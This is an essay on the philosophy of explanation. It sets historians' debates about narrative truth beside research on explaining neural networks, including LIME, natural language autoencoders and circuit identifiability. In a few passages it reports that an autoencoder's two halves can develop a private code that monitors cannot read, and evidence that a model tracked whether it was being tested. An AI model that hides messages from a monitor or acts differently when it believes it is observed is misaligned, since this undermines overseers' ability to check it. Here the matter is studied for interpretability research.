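The ranking has reversed, although the weather and the theories are the same. Dismissing "Minnesotan" as an artificial word with an "if and only if" in its definition doesn't help, because someone who grew up with Miller's vocabulary would have to define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan" and could dismiss it for the same reason.

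One reply is that some properties mark real divisions in nature, and that hot, rainy and windy are among them while Minnesotan is not. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that mature science would discover which properties these are. Until it does, nobody can be sure which of two theories is closer to the truth, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the real properties might be recognised by their role in causes and effects. Tichý instead denied that the two vocabularies express the same statements, since "cold, rainy, windy" is one change away from the truth in the ordinary vocabulary and its supposed translation is three changes away in Miller's. This removes the contradiction but has a serious drawback, because two groups of forecasters could observe the same weather and make corresponding forecasts, one close to the truth and the other far from it, with no common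 scale for comparing them.

Miller's example was about theories in general, but it seems to apply to neural networks too, because researchers choose the features they use to describe activations. One researcher might use "European" and "northern" as basic features of cities, while another uses "European" and "European if and only if northern". If so, a score such as "18 of the 20 claims in this explanation are true" depends partly on the list of features, and another list might give a different score or even favour a rival explanation. Such a score is still useful if the researcher fixed the features beforehand and had a reason for choosing them. Interventions may provide that reason. For example, a heater can make a place hot without affecting the rain or the wind. Nothing comparable can make it hot without affecting whether it is Minnesotan or Arizonan, because it would also have to start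 or stop both the rain and the wind. In a network, researchers can similarly look for features that they can change one at a time with predictable effects on the output.

### Falsehoods that help

Some false claims are in an explanation on purpose. The ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT$$

relates the pressure $P$ and volume $V$ of a gas to the amount of gas $n$ and its temperature $T$, with $R$ a constant. The usual explanation of the law treats molecules as tiny elastic balls that don't attract one another. No such molecules exist, but the explanation helps students understand why a sealed container of gas is under more pressure when it is hot. Philosophers call a deliberate misdescription of this kind an idealisation.

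Catherine Elgin concludes from such cases that understanding doesn't require every part of an explanation to be true. She argues that a falsehood can be true enough for the purpose, and that it can bring out a pattern that a more accurate account would obscure. Michael Strevens gives truth a larger role. In his view, a physicist who assumes that molecules don't attract one another conveys that the attraction makes no difference to the behaviour in question, and for a thin gas this is true. Elgin and Strevens agree that the gas law explains something but disagree about whether the false assumption itself contributes to the explanation.

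Those who side with Strevens can require that readers be able to recognise an idealisation as false, and that it leave out only what makes no difference. The philosopher Angela Potochnik has a counterexample to the second requirement. Vampire bats feed other bats that have found no food, and biologists explain this with a model in which pairs of bats repeatedly choose whether to share. The model has an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect how a trait spreads, but the biologists left them out because including them would have obscured the advantage of sharing. A defender of the requirement could reply that the model shows only how sharing could have evolved, and that showing how it did evolve takes further evidence. Oh uses a similar distinction, from the philosopher Emily Sullivan, between explaining how something possibly happens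 and how it actually happens.

The same question arises for LIME, a popular method for explaining AI decisions. To explain why a model rejected a loan application, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the decisions, giving more importance to the copies most like the original. The weights indicate how much income, debt and so on mattered. But the model doesn't compute a weighted sum, and the sum sometimes gives a different decision. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that methods which only approximate a model can't provide real understanding of it.

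Some philosophers answer that LIME's weighted sum is an idealisation, like the ideal gas law. It is simple enough to follow, and it shows which features made no difference by giving them a weight of zero. In a well-known example, LIME revealed that a model for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background. That claim was true and useful, even though the weighted sum was false as a description of the model's computation.

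This defence is convincing when readers know how LIME works. A weight of zero means that small changes to a feature make no difference to this application. A loan applicant who learns that the number of existing loans had a weight of zero may conclude that taking out ten more would do no harm, which could be wrong. Physicists know that the gas law is an idealisation and roughly when it fails, but most applicants don't know that LIME's explanation is an approximation or when it fails.

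Oh, following the philosophers Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz, describes the wider problem as a dilemma. People can only understand complex modern networks through simplifications, so an explanation has to give up either some accuracy or its usefulness. Oh relaxes the demand for truth when scientists use a model to learn about something in the world, such as the course of a disease, but keeps factual accuracy as the aim when they explain the model's own behaviour. Oh's defence of approximation therefore gives only limited support to a false account of what happened inside a network.

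An unnoticed mistake isn't an idealisation on anyone's view, because its author didn't choose it, readers can't allow for it, and nobody has checked whether it makes a difference.

### Descriptions of activations in plain English

Several recent systems produce such mistakes in large numbers. They use language models to describe the activations of other language models in ordinary English, and researchers can check many of the resulting claims. The best known are natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at the AI company Anthropic. An autoencoder is a network that compresses something and then tries to restore it. Here the compressed version is a piece of text:

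1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers record its activations in one layer at one word or word-fragment. This gives a long list of numbers, $h$.
2. A modified copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives $h$ and writes a short description.
3. Another modified copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a list of numbers, $\hat{h}$.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible.

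The resulting score is 1 if the reconstructor recovers $h$ perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. Anthropic's systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The training does not reward descriptions for being true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a good score shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activations. A false description can also identify something. If everyone in a village wrongly believes that Napoleon once slept in the house by the bridge, a visitor who asks for "the house where Napoleon slept" will be directed to that house.

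Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the individual claims. They ran the system for Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, on ordinary texts and had a smaller model split the descriptions into claims and compare each with the text. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64 per cent of claims about the general theme were correct, compared with 28 per cent of those about people or other named things and 24 per cent of those about details. For one text on Korean historical records, the description gave the correct subject but named a source the text didn't mention.

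Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur from one word to the next, because these are more often true. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions kept mentioning a Russian-speaking user long before the model wrote any Russian. The descriptions were wrong about many details, but this theme led the researchers to look for and find the cause, which was faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

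The reconstruction score is a poor guide to which claims are true. On average, removing true claims from a description lowered the score more than removing false ones, but the effect was too noisy to judge individual claims. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested a publicly available autoencoder for a smaller model by replacing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives. The score was 0.84 on a similar scale from chance to perfect, yet only about 2 per cent of the replacements noticeably lowered it. The 2 per cent figure doesn't measure how many claims were true, and it probably understates how many affected the score, since a control test for a topic known to be present detected it only 28 per cent of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions made little difference to the score, while hiding their content words ruined it. Dingeto concludes that the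 gist accounts for most of the score.

Before the main training, the verbaliser is normally trained on another model's guesses about what the model under study might be representing. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment in which these guesses were related to the text but false. After the main training, the autoencoder that had started from false guesses scored 0.68 and the normal one 0.70, but only 0.7 per cent of the misled system's claims fitted the text, compared with 7.6 per cent for the normal one. Both percentages are far below Anthropic's, even though Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system had a lower score, 0.61. The misled system probably scored almost as well as the normal one partly because its verbaliser still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the part of a description that deals with the last word contributes most to the reconstruction.

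The verbaliser and reconstructor might also develop a private code, in which false wording carries information that only the reconstructor can use. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on artificial texts whose contents were known exactly. With a separately trained reconstructor, most of the false wording no longer helped, but the true claims still did. The evidence from ordinary texts is more reassuring, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues lost little accuracy when they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) reports much the same for 60 conversations that an outside model reworded, although a few rewordings caused large losses.

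Such systems don't always get themes right and details wrong. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a system to recreate a short text from a model's activations. Another model then used only the recreated text to answer one question about the original's gist and one about a detail. On one model, the system scored 0.42 for gist and 0.50 for detail before the final stage of training, and three existing systems that answer questions directly from activations also did better on detail than on gist. The final stage raised the new system's scores to 0.59 and 0.62.

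These results probably don't conflict with Anthropic's, because the two studies measured different things. Zhao and colleagues measured how often the answer to a prepared question could be recovered, using texts of at most 64 words or word-fragments. Anthropic measured how many of the claims its system produced without such questions were true. A system can recover many details and still produce many false ones alongside them. Two measures of detail can also disagree. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded a system for gist alone, its answers to the detail questions improved, but the names and numbers in its recreated texts matched the originals less closely than before.

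Zhao and colleagues also tested the systems on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' medical notes. The three existing systems gave a false name for 87 to 99 per cent of the patients and the right name for at most 9 per cent. The new system gave a false name for 10 per cent and the right one for 3 per cent, and usually gave no name. Judged only by correct names, it did worse than two of the three older systems. But a description with no name is visibly incomplete, while an invented name looks just like a real one. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that verbalisers may need training on the same kind of data as the model they describe, so those that are accurate on familiar texts may not be accurate on medical notes.

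All these checks compare a description with the text the model was reading. Claims about what the model itself was doing can't be checked this way, and they are the ones people most want to know about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions to find out whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. Descriptions that mentioned a test became more common when the model was taking one and when the researchers pushed its activations towards a pattern associated with being tested. They tended to become rarer when the researchers made the test questions more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But an internal signal that the text looks artificial, or has the format of an exam, would have responded the same way. The uncertain part here is the theme itself, "the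 model believes it is being tested", and correcting the details around it would not settle whether it is true.

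## Can a narrative be true as a whole?

Philosophers of history have argued since the 1960s about whether a narrative thesis can be true. "The model believes it is being tested" is such a thesis about an AI. Some philosophers think only a narrative's individual sentences can be true or false, while others think a whole narrative can match or fail to match what happened.

### Two histories of the Dust Bowl

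In the 1930s, drought and dust storms ruined farms across the southern Great Plains of the United States. In the decades before, farmers had ploughed up huge areas of grassland to grow wheat. Many families left and many others stayed. The federal government paid for soil conservation, and around 1940 the rain returned.

In 1979 the historians Paul Bonnifield and Donald Worster each published a history of the Dust Bowl. *Periodizing Landscape Change*, a handout for students of landscape history, points out that the two books make opposite moral claims. Bonnifield presents the Dust Bowl as a test that proved human fortitude, while Worster blames greed and environmental irresponsibility. The books also divide up the time differently to support these claims. A story about greed has to include the years of ploughing, when the greed occurred, but a story about fortitude can treat those years as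 background and focus on what happened once the rain stopped.

Even the usual name for the events favours some stories over others. Uekötter (2015) observes in *Meaning of Moving Sand* that "Dust Bowl" draws attention to the storms and away from the drought that came before them.

Suppose two books describe the same event, and every sentence about it in each book is true. It is still unclear whether both books are true as a whole, whether only one is, or whether the question makes no sense.

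### Why true histories don't add up

Mink approached the question by comparing history with fiction. In Sophocles' *Oedipus the King*, Creon is shrewd and conventional, and in *Antigone* he is stubborn to the point of blasphemy. Nobody thinks this makes either play mistaken. But if two historians described a politician so differently, readers would want to know who was right, because both claim to describe one man in one past. If two histories are true, they should therefore fit together into a longer one. If they don't fit, historians should revise or reject one of them.

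Mink thought that narratives can't be joined like this, because each has its own beginning, middle and end. If Sophocles' plays formed a single play, he remarked, they would be its acts. Suppose a history of the Dust Bowl ends with rain falling on the farms of those who stayed. A second history tells how farmers on the same land later pumped water out of the ground faster than the rain could replace it. If someone joins the two, the rain becomes a pause between two periods of overuse instead of an ending, and the farmers' endurance looks different. Every sentence of the first history can stay, but its thesis is lost.

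Mink traced the expectation that histories should add up to the eighteenth-century idea of universal history, according to which all human events belong to one story with one theme. In May 1789, less than two months before the French Revolution began, Friedrich Schiller told an audience in Jena that only universal history could explain how Europe had achieved a lasting peace. Hardly anyone now believes that a person could write such a history, but Mink thought that people still treat the past as an untold story that historians discover rather than invent. He rejected this assumption because, in his view, individual facts about the past are fixed but their significance is not, and "it is we who make the past determinate in that respect" (quoted by van den Akker).

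Mink also mentioned a more general puzzle, that nobody had yet stated a rule for what belongs in a narrative. Causal connection isn't enough, since most of an event's causes and effects don't belong in a given story. For example, ploughing the plains wore out many ploughs, but a history of the Dust Bowl can leave that out.

The groundwater example also suggests a reply to Mink. Either the first history implied that the farmers' troubles were over, and the second corrects it, or it implied only that this drought was over, and the two are compatible. Mink's puzzle requires a thesis that the longer history neither refutes nor keeps, and such a thesis is harder to find than his argument makes it seem.

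### One set of events, four plots

Hayden White thought that historians turn a list of events into a story by giving it a plot. He distinguished four kinds of plot, which *Stories About History* (2002) lists as romance, comedy, tragedy and satire. The Dust Bowl could be told as any of them. In a romance, the farmers struggle against nature and win. A comedy, in White's sense, ends in reconciliation, so the farmers learn to conserve the soil and come to terms with the land. In a tragedy, the ambition that made them rich in the 1920s ruins them in the 1930s. In a satire, the farmers learn nothing and plough up the grass again when the price of wheat rises.

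White believed that historians choose a plot for reasons that are ultimately moral or aesthetic, and that the evidence doesn't determine their choice. He therefore called a true story "virtually a contradiction in terms", a remark that Pihlainen discusses in *Narrative Truth*. White accepted that single statements about the past can be true. He thought that histories contain both factual and figurative truths, and on this view a thesis such as Worster's would be true in the way that a good metaphor is. Pihlainen defends a similar view, in which narrative truth is an insight that authors create by shaping their material. He adds that people can use such insights to decide how to act without believing that the whole story is literally true.

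*Stories About History* accepts much of White's account of plots but rejects his more relativistic conclusions. A good reason to reject them is that plots have factual requirements. The tragedy only works if the farmers' ploughing helped to cause the storms. If the soil would have blown away just as badly under grass, the farmers were merely unlucky. The romance requires that their efforts helped them survive. So four plots may fit a bare list of events, but fewer may fit once the causes are known. White himself later conceded that the facts would rule out a comic history of the Third Reich if its author meant it literally.

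Even so, two historians who agree about every cause could write different kinds of story, one a romance about the families who stayed and the other a tragedy about the land.

### Proposals for seeing the past

Ankersmit explains this freedom by treating a historical narrative as a proposal to see part of the past in a certain way. A proposal such as "Let's meet at six" can be a bad one, but it can't be false. In Ankersmit's view, each sentence in Worster's book describes the plains and also helps define what Worster means by "the Dust Bowl". Bonnifield's sentences define something else under the same name. A reader who asks which book is right about the Dust Bowl assumes that both describe the same thing, already marked out from the rest of the past.

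Proposals can still be better or worse. Ankersmit judges them mainly by scope, which is how far the whole narrative's view goes beyond what its separate sentences state. A history that presents a bank loan, a tractor advertisement and a dust storm as expressions of one attitude to land has a wider scope than one that only reports all three, even if both cover the same few years.

But conspiracy theories can do very well by this standard. A skilful one uses a startling thesis to connect dozens of true, apparently unrelated facts. Ankersmit could reject it for any false sentences it contained, but most people would say the thesis is false too.

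Chiel van den Akker develops Ankersmit's view by claiming that the sentences of a history are true or false but its thesis is neither. The main example is the historian Glenda Sluga's thesis that the modern international order was an invention of post-Napoleonic Europe. Sluga argues that the writer Germaine de Staël and salons run by women played an important part in this. Nobody disputes that the salons existed, and whether they influenced politics is also an ordinary empirical question. But according to van den Akker, no evidence could confirm that the salons were part of "the invention of the international order", because a reader has to finish the book to learn what Sluga means by the phrase. Someone who objects that an international order had existed since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 misses her point. The thesis resembles a command to see the past in these terms, and commands are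 neither true nor false.

Van den Akker uses this distinction to resolve Mink's puzzle. Histories do add up, since each increases what historians of the subject know in common, but their theses don't, because each new thesis is meant to improve on the old ones. Bonnifield and Worster have therefore both added to knowledge of the plains, but a reader still has to choose between their ways of seeing the region. Historians can discuss that choice rationally by comparing the consistency, originality and scope of the two theses.

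The philosopher David Weberman objected that it is hard to see how anyone could compare narratives for truth or accuracy without the past as a standard. Van den Akker calls the objection circular because it assumes that accuracy is what matters. But van den Akker also allows that a thesis can misrepresent the past by missing the significance of what people did, which sounds like a kind of inaccuracy. After describing how later historians treated salons as the opposite of modern diplomacy, Sluga writes of 1812 that "that's not what happened, at all". Van den Akker takes her to be rejecting a rival description of the events, but the simpler reading is that she thinks the other historians got the events wrong.

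It is also unclear how much of a narrative thesis remains once causal claims are excluded. Van den Akker accepts that "Reagan's foreign policy ended the Cold War" is true or false, so he doesn't count it as a narrative thesis. By the same standard, "greed caused the Dust Bowl" is a causal claim that evidence can settle. The remaining thesis would be that the Dust Bowl was a testament to greed, but few readers would still see it that way after learning that greed didn't help cause it.

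### Selection, causes and importance

The philosopher Noël Carroll gave the best-known realist answer to White. White thought that historians' stories are fictions partly because they leave out nearly everything that happened. Carroll replied that leaving things out does not make an account false. A map of the southern plains that shows the rivers but not the fences isn't false. Calling every selective history a fiction assumes that a true history must be a complete copy of the past, and no science meets that standard either.

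Carroll thought a narrative differs from a list because its earlier events contribute causally to later ones, usually as necessary conditions. Those causal connections either existed or didn't. David Velleman disagreed with Carroll, arguing that a story explains by taking its audience through a series of emotions to a resolution. *The Cognitive Function of Narratives* sides with Carroll on this, although it agrees with Mink that narrative is a form of understanding that theory can't replace.

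On Carroll's view, Bonnifield and Worster can both be right if they select different parts of the same causal history. But if one says that ploughing made the storms worse and the other denies it, one of them is wrong. Historians can investigate by comparing ploughed and unploughed land in the same drought.

Claims about importance are less straightforward. Suppose that someone knew how many dust storms a district would have had in each of four situations (the numbers are invented):

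| | Grass left in place | Grass ploughed up |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal rain** | 2 | 4 |
| **Drought** | 10 | 50 |

Drought and ploughing together led to 48 extra storms. Without the ploughing there would have been 40 fewer storms (83 per cent of the 48), and without the drought there would have been 46 fewer (96 per cent). The percentages add up to 179 because most of the storms needed both causes. One historian could truthfully write that farmers could have avoided five-sixths of the extra storms by leaving the grass alone, and another that nearly all of them would not have happened in normal weather. Readers of the two histories would get very different impressions of what caused the storms, even though the two claims are consistent.

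The table supports the claim that the drought made more difference. Worster could accept this and still put the ploughing at the centre of his story, because the farmers could have left the grass alone but nobody could have prevented the drought. "Important" would then mean something like "what people should have done differently", which is partly a moral judgement. Realists have a strong case about the causal part of a thesis, and van den Akker also leaves causal claims to the evidence. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the moral part and whether a thesis has any other part.

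David Carr defended a stronger realism, arguing that people act on plans and that a plan already has a beginning, a middle and an end. A farmer who decided in 1934 to hold on until the rain came back was living a story of endurance before any historian told it, and a whole community can do the same. So Bonnifield's thesis had something in the past to match.

Van den Akker answers that historians know how things turned out and the people they write about don't. In 1925 nobody could have known they were ploughing a field that would blow away ten years later, but histories are full of descriptions like that. Pihlainen adds that if people constantly tell stories about their own lives, this shows that storytelling is common but has no bearing on the stories historians construct. Carr's argument does show that "they saw themselves as holding out" can be plainly true, but it doesn't show that the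 Dust Bowl as a whole was a test of fortitude.

### Does a network contain its own explanation?

Mink denied that the past contains an untold story. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a trained neural network does contain something similar, an explanation of its own behaviour that researchers can extract. They call it the ur-explanation and define it as the idealised explanation of what the network does on a certain range of inputs, in terms of the structures it has learned.

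This allows them to define faithfulness without mentioning any particular test. Let $E$ be a researcher's explanation, $M$ the network and $D$ the range of inputs. For each layer $i$, the explanation implies certain activations $s_i$, and the network has activations $x_i$. $E$ is explanatorily faithful to $M$ to the extent that

$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{at every layer } i, \text{ for inputs in } D$$

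An explanation is behaviourally faithful if its final outputs match the system's. This is a weaker condition than explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the intermediate steps to match. Suppose one program computes $a^2 - b^2$ by squaring both numbers and subtracting, while another computes $(a+b)(a-b)$. Given 5 and 3, the first program computes 25 and 9, the second computes 8 and 2, and both return 16. "It subtracts one square from another" is behaviourally faithful to both programs but explanatorily faithful only to the first.

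To argue that researchers can recognise a faithful explanation when they have one, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument. Putnam said that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were nowhere near the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this twice:

1. Networks make accurate predictions about things they didn't meet in training. This would be a miracle if their internal structure didn't correspond, at least roughly, to the structure of what they make predictions about.
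2. Suppose that an explanation of a network correctly predicts its activations at every layer, and that interventions confirm what those activations represent. This would be a miracle if the explanation didn't roughly match the ur-explanation.

The second step is stronger when the predictions are harder to get right by accident. Suppose researchers consider 100 explanations of a network, one of which is true and certain to pass a test. If each false explanation has a 5 per cent chance of passing, about five of the 99 will pass too, so an explanation that passes has roughly a one in six chance of being true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that an early formal version of Putnam's argument overlooked this problem, and they rely on a later version that avoids it by accounting for how often theories in a field succeed. Interpretability has only a short record. The interventions that seemed to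 support the coset account of the permutation networks also gave much the same results on networks where the account was false.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that each network's ur-explanation is unique, but their argument doesn't establish this. An explanation's success may be good evidence that it gets something right without being evidence that no other explanation does.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't claim that one explanation is best for everyone. Someone who wants a guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly in the right direction. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that people must also decide how to measure precision. People's purposes therefore affect which explanation they should look for, but once they have chosen a measure, those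 purposes don't affect how well an explanation matches the network.

The true explanation might also be one that nobody can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that people can understand it "explanatory optimism". They say research on the inner workings of networks depends on this optimism, but they don't argue that it is true.

### Fitting everything anyone can observe

Bas van Fraassen, the philosopher who developed constructive empiricism, answered Putnam that scientists throw out theories that make bad predictions, so the success of the remaining theories is no more surprising than surviving mice running away from cats. Similarly, when researchers explain a network, they publish the explanations that passed their tests.

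A constructive empiricist thinks a good theory has to be right about everything observable, including what nobody happens to observe. Accepting a theory about electrons means believing that it meets this condition, and a scientist can do that without believing that electrons exist. Van Fraassen thinks that also believing in electrons adds a risk of error but no new predictions.

This view gives an unusual result when applied to networks, because so much of a network is open to inspection. Nobody can see an activation by looking at a computer chip, but anyone can read its value on a screen or work it out by hand from the weights. If activations count as observable, an explanation has to be right about them too, which is nearly as much as Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask. A constructive empiricist would still withhold belief in features, the things that activations supposedly stand for. Ayonrinde and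 Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, since researchers have to infer both.

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that scientists are entitled to believe in electrons once they can use them to do other things, such as changing the charge on a metal ball. Researchers would do something similar if they changed the answer from "Rome" to "New York" by setting unit 212, the supposed latitude unit, to its value for "Cairo". A constructive empiricist could accept the result but say it showed only that changing this number changes the answer. Cairo is further south than Rome, but it is also outside Europe, so the number might stand for either fact.

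The constructive empiricist's caution is therefore reasonable when an explanation assigns a meaning to an activation. It is less helpful when people ask about cases that never arise. Van Fraassen required a theory to fit every observable thing that actually happens, whether or not anyone observes it, but not what would have happened in other circumstances. If nobody ever asks the model about Athens and Montreal, "it picks the European city" might fit every answer it ever gives, even if it would have picked Montreal. Yet its answer to that question follows from its weights by arithmetic, and someone deciding whether to rely on the model wants an explanation that predicts that answer correctly.

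### More than one correct description

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) accept that explanations can describe real mechanisms but doubt that there is only one right way to divide a network into parts. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers decide how many features the tool can use, and if they allow more, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. A feature for cities might become one for European cities and one for American cities.

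Researchers have no principled way to choose between the coarse list and the fine one, and many take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues suggest that there may be no single true list to find. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. They can treat a nerve cell's firing as a single step in one explanation and explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels in another. Williams and colleagues favour explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models that cut across one another and serve different aims. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

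A realist can accept the examples from biology, because explanations at different levels aren't rivals. The harder case is two ways of dividing the same activations at the same level. Suppose two units have activations of 3 and −1. A researcher could record their sum, 2, and their difference, 4, without losing any information. But if the network's next step turns negative activations into zero, the original pair becomes 3 and 0. Applying the same step to the sum and difference would change neither, so the pair would still be 3 and −1. The step therefore works on the separate activations, and an explanation that says it works on their sum and difference is false.

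Elsewhere in the network, the next step might only add further numbers to these two activations. Then it makes no difference which description the researcher uses, because adding to the separate activations has the same effect as adding the corresponding amounts to their sum and difference. So pluralism could be right about one part of a network and wrong about another, and researchers would have to look at the operations in each part to find out.

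### What changes when researchers can intervene

A historian could observe at most one of the four numbers in the table of dust storms for a given district and year, and would have to estimate the rest. Researchers studying a network can measure all four by running it with each combination of the two causes present or absent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers can also repeat each run exactly and change any activation at any point. This avoids the historian's problems of lost evidence and causes that nobody can remove. It also avoids much of Mink's problem about combinations, at least for small networks like those that multiply permutations.

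Explanations of mechanisms are also easier to combine than histories. Suppose one researcher explains how a model works out a city's latitude and another explains how it compares two latitudes. In the joint explanation, the end of the first account becomes the middle of a longer one, but everything in it stays true. But if the first researcher had said that this part of the model was for answering geography questions, researchers might have to drop that claim on discovering that the model also uses the part to predict the weather.

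Mink argued that people need the principles of mechanics to understand how a clock works, and that these principles also tell them how to describe its parts. They need a narrative to understand how a particular clock was bought, lost, pawned and blamed for a missed appointment, because what is relevant about the clock keeps changing. An account of how a network adds numbers is like an account of how the clock works. Van den Akker likewise distinguishes narrative theses from the empirical theses of the sciences, and "the model answered by comparing the latitudes" looks like an empirical thesis. The historians' arguments therefore give little reason to deny that it is true or false.

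An incident involving an AI agent is more like the story of the missed appointment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi limit their claims to the model itself and warn that these explanations may not account for a system in which the model works with tools or other models. Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face might be able to rerun the same model on the same text, but they can't recreate the platform, its staff and the other agents as they were that July.

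Interventions also don't help with every claim about a network. Even after someone measures all four numbers in a table like the one for the dust storms, the two causes still account for 179 per cent of the effect. And someone who explains why the coin-collecting agent moved right still has to decide where to begin. The explanation could start with the picture on the screen and follow the activations to the move, or it could start months earlier, with the training levels in which the coin was always on the right. Experiments could confirm both accounts, but the first will probably lead readers to look for a fault in the agent, and the second to look at the people who designed the levels.

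## How many explanations can fit one small network?

If a network is small enough, researchers can list every candidate explanation of a given kind and test them all to see whether several succeed equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks that compute simple logical functions. For one network, more than 45,000 explanations passed the tests.

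They wanted to know whether explanations of networks are identifiable. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the evidence allows only one value for it. The $10 total was not enough to identify how many apples and oranges the basket held, but also knowing that it held seven pieces of fruit would have been. An explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a stated set of criteria.

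### A unit with two readings

The main example is XOR, short for "exclusive or". It takes two inputs, $A$ and $B$, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A hallway light with a switch at each end often works this way.

Here is a network that computes XOR with two hidden units (the weights are invented to keep the sums short):

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A + B), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2A + 2B - 1), \qquad y = 3h_1 - 2h_2$$

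| $A$ | $B$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

An explanation in terms of logic has to treat each activation as "on" or "off", so it needs a cut, a value above which the unit counts as on. The activation of $h_1$ is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. With a cut at 0.5, $h_1$ is on when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. With a cut at 1.5, it is on only when both are 1, so it computes AND. The four activations give no reason to prefer either cut, and the same two cuts also make $h_2$ either OR or AND.

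Two of the four combinations fail. If both units are OR, they are both on for the last three inputs, yet the output is 1 for two of those inputs and 0 for the third. If both are AND, the first three inputs look alike and again have different outputs. The other two combinations work. Either $h_1$ is OR, $h_2$ is AND, and the output is on when $h_1$ is on and $h_2$ is off, or the units have each other's roles. Both explanations use the same formula,

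$$(A \text{ OR } B) \text{ AND NOT } (A \text{ AND } B)$$

but they disagree about which unit does what.

Explanations can also disagree about the formula. *Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about the experiment, describes a network with three hidden units that compute $A$, $B$ and "$A$ AND $B$". Its output unit is on when

$$h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Two imaginary students, Alice and Bob, study the weights. Alice groups the sum as $(h_1 - h_3) + (h_2 - h_3)$. Her first bracket is 1 only for "$A$ but not $B$" and her second only for "$B$ but not $A$". The total exceeds ½ if either bracket is 1, so she concludes that the output unit computes an OR:

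$$(A \text{ AND NOT } B) \text{ OR } (B \text{ AND NOT } A)$$

Bob adds 1 to both sides and groups the sum as $(1 - h_3) + (h_1 + h_2 - h_3) > \tfrac{3}{2}$. His first bracket is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and his second is 1 if at least one input is 1. The total exceeds 3/2 only if both brackets are 1, so Bob concludes that the output unit computes an AND. The two students agree about every weight and activation and have only added up the same numbers in a different order, so the blog post goes too far when it concludes that the existence of a true mechanism is subjective.

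### Searching from the circuit or from the algorithm

Researchers usually look for explanations in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both.

One strategy, called "where-then-what", is to find a circuit that can do the network's job by itself and then interpret it. To find such a circuit, researchers remove some of the network's units and connections and run what is left. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the remaining circuit and the whole network give different answers, so a perfect circuit has an error of 0. With four inputs, one mismatch makes the error 25 per cent.

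To interpret a perfect circuit, the researcher assigns each unit a logic gate, such as OR or AND, and a rule for reading its activation as on or off. This mapping is consistent if, on every input, applying each unit's gate to the on-or-off values of the units that feed into it gives that unit's own on-or-off value. This test ruled out two of the four combinations for the invented network.

The opposite strategy, "what-then-where", begins with an algorithm that the network might be following, such as Alice's formula. The researcher then looks for activations that play the part of each step. The test is causal alignment, which means that changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network:

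1. Run the network on one input, such as (0, 0), and then on another, such as (1, 1).
2. Repeat the first run, but replace the activations that supposedly carry out one step with their values from the second run.
3. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, by giving that step the value it has for the second input.
4. Check whether the network and the algorithm now give the same answer.

The share of such swaps on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, and a perfect score is 1.

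In the invented network, swapping $h_1$ from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0) makes $h_1 = 2$ while $h_2$ stays at 0. The output becomes 6, which counts as on. If $h_1$ is OR and $h_2$ is AND, the output should be on, because OR is now on and AND is still off. If the roles are reversed, the output should be off. The swap therefore refutes the second explanation, and the first correctly predicts the result of every possible swap. The consistency test could not distinguish the two because no ordinary input produces $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 0$ together.

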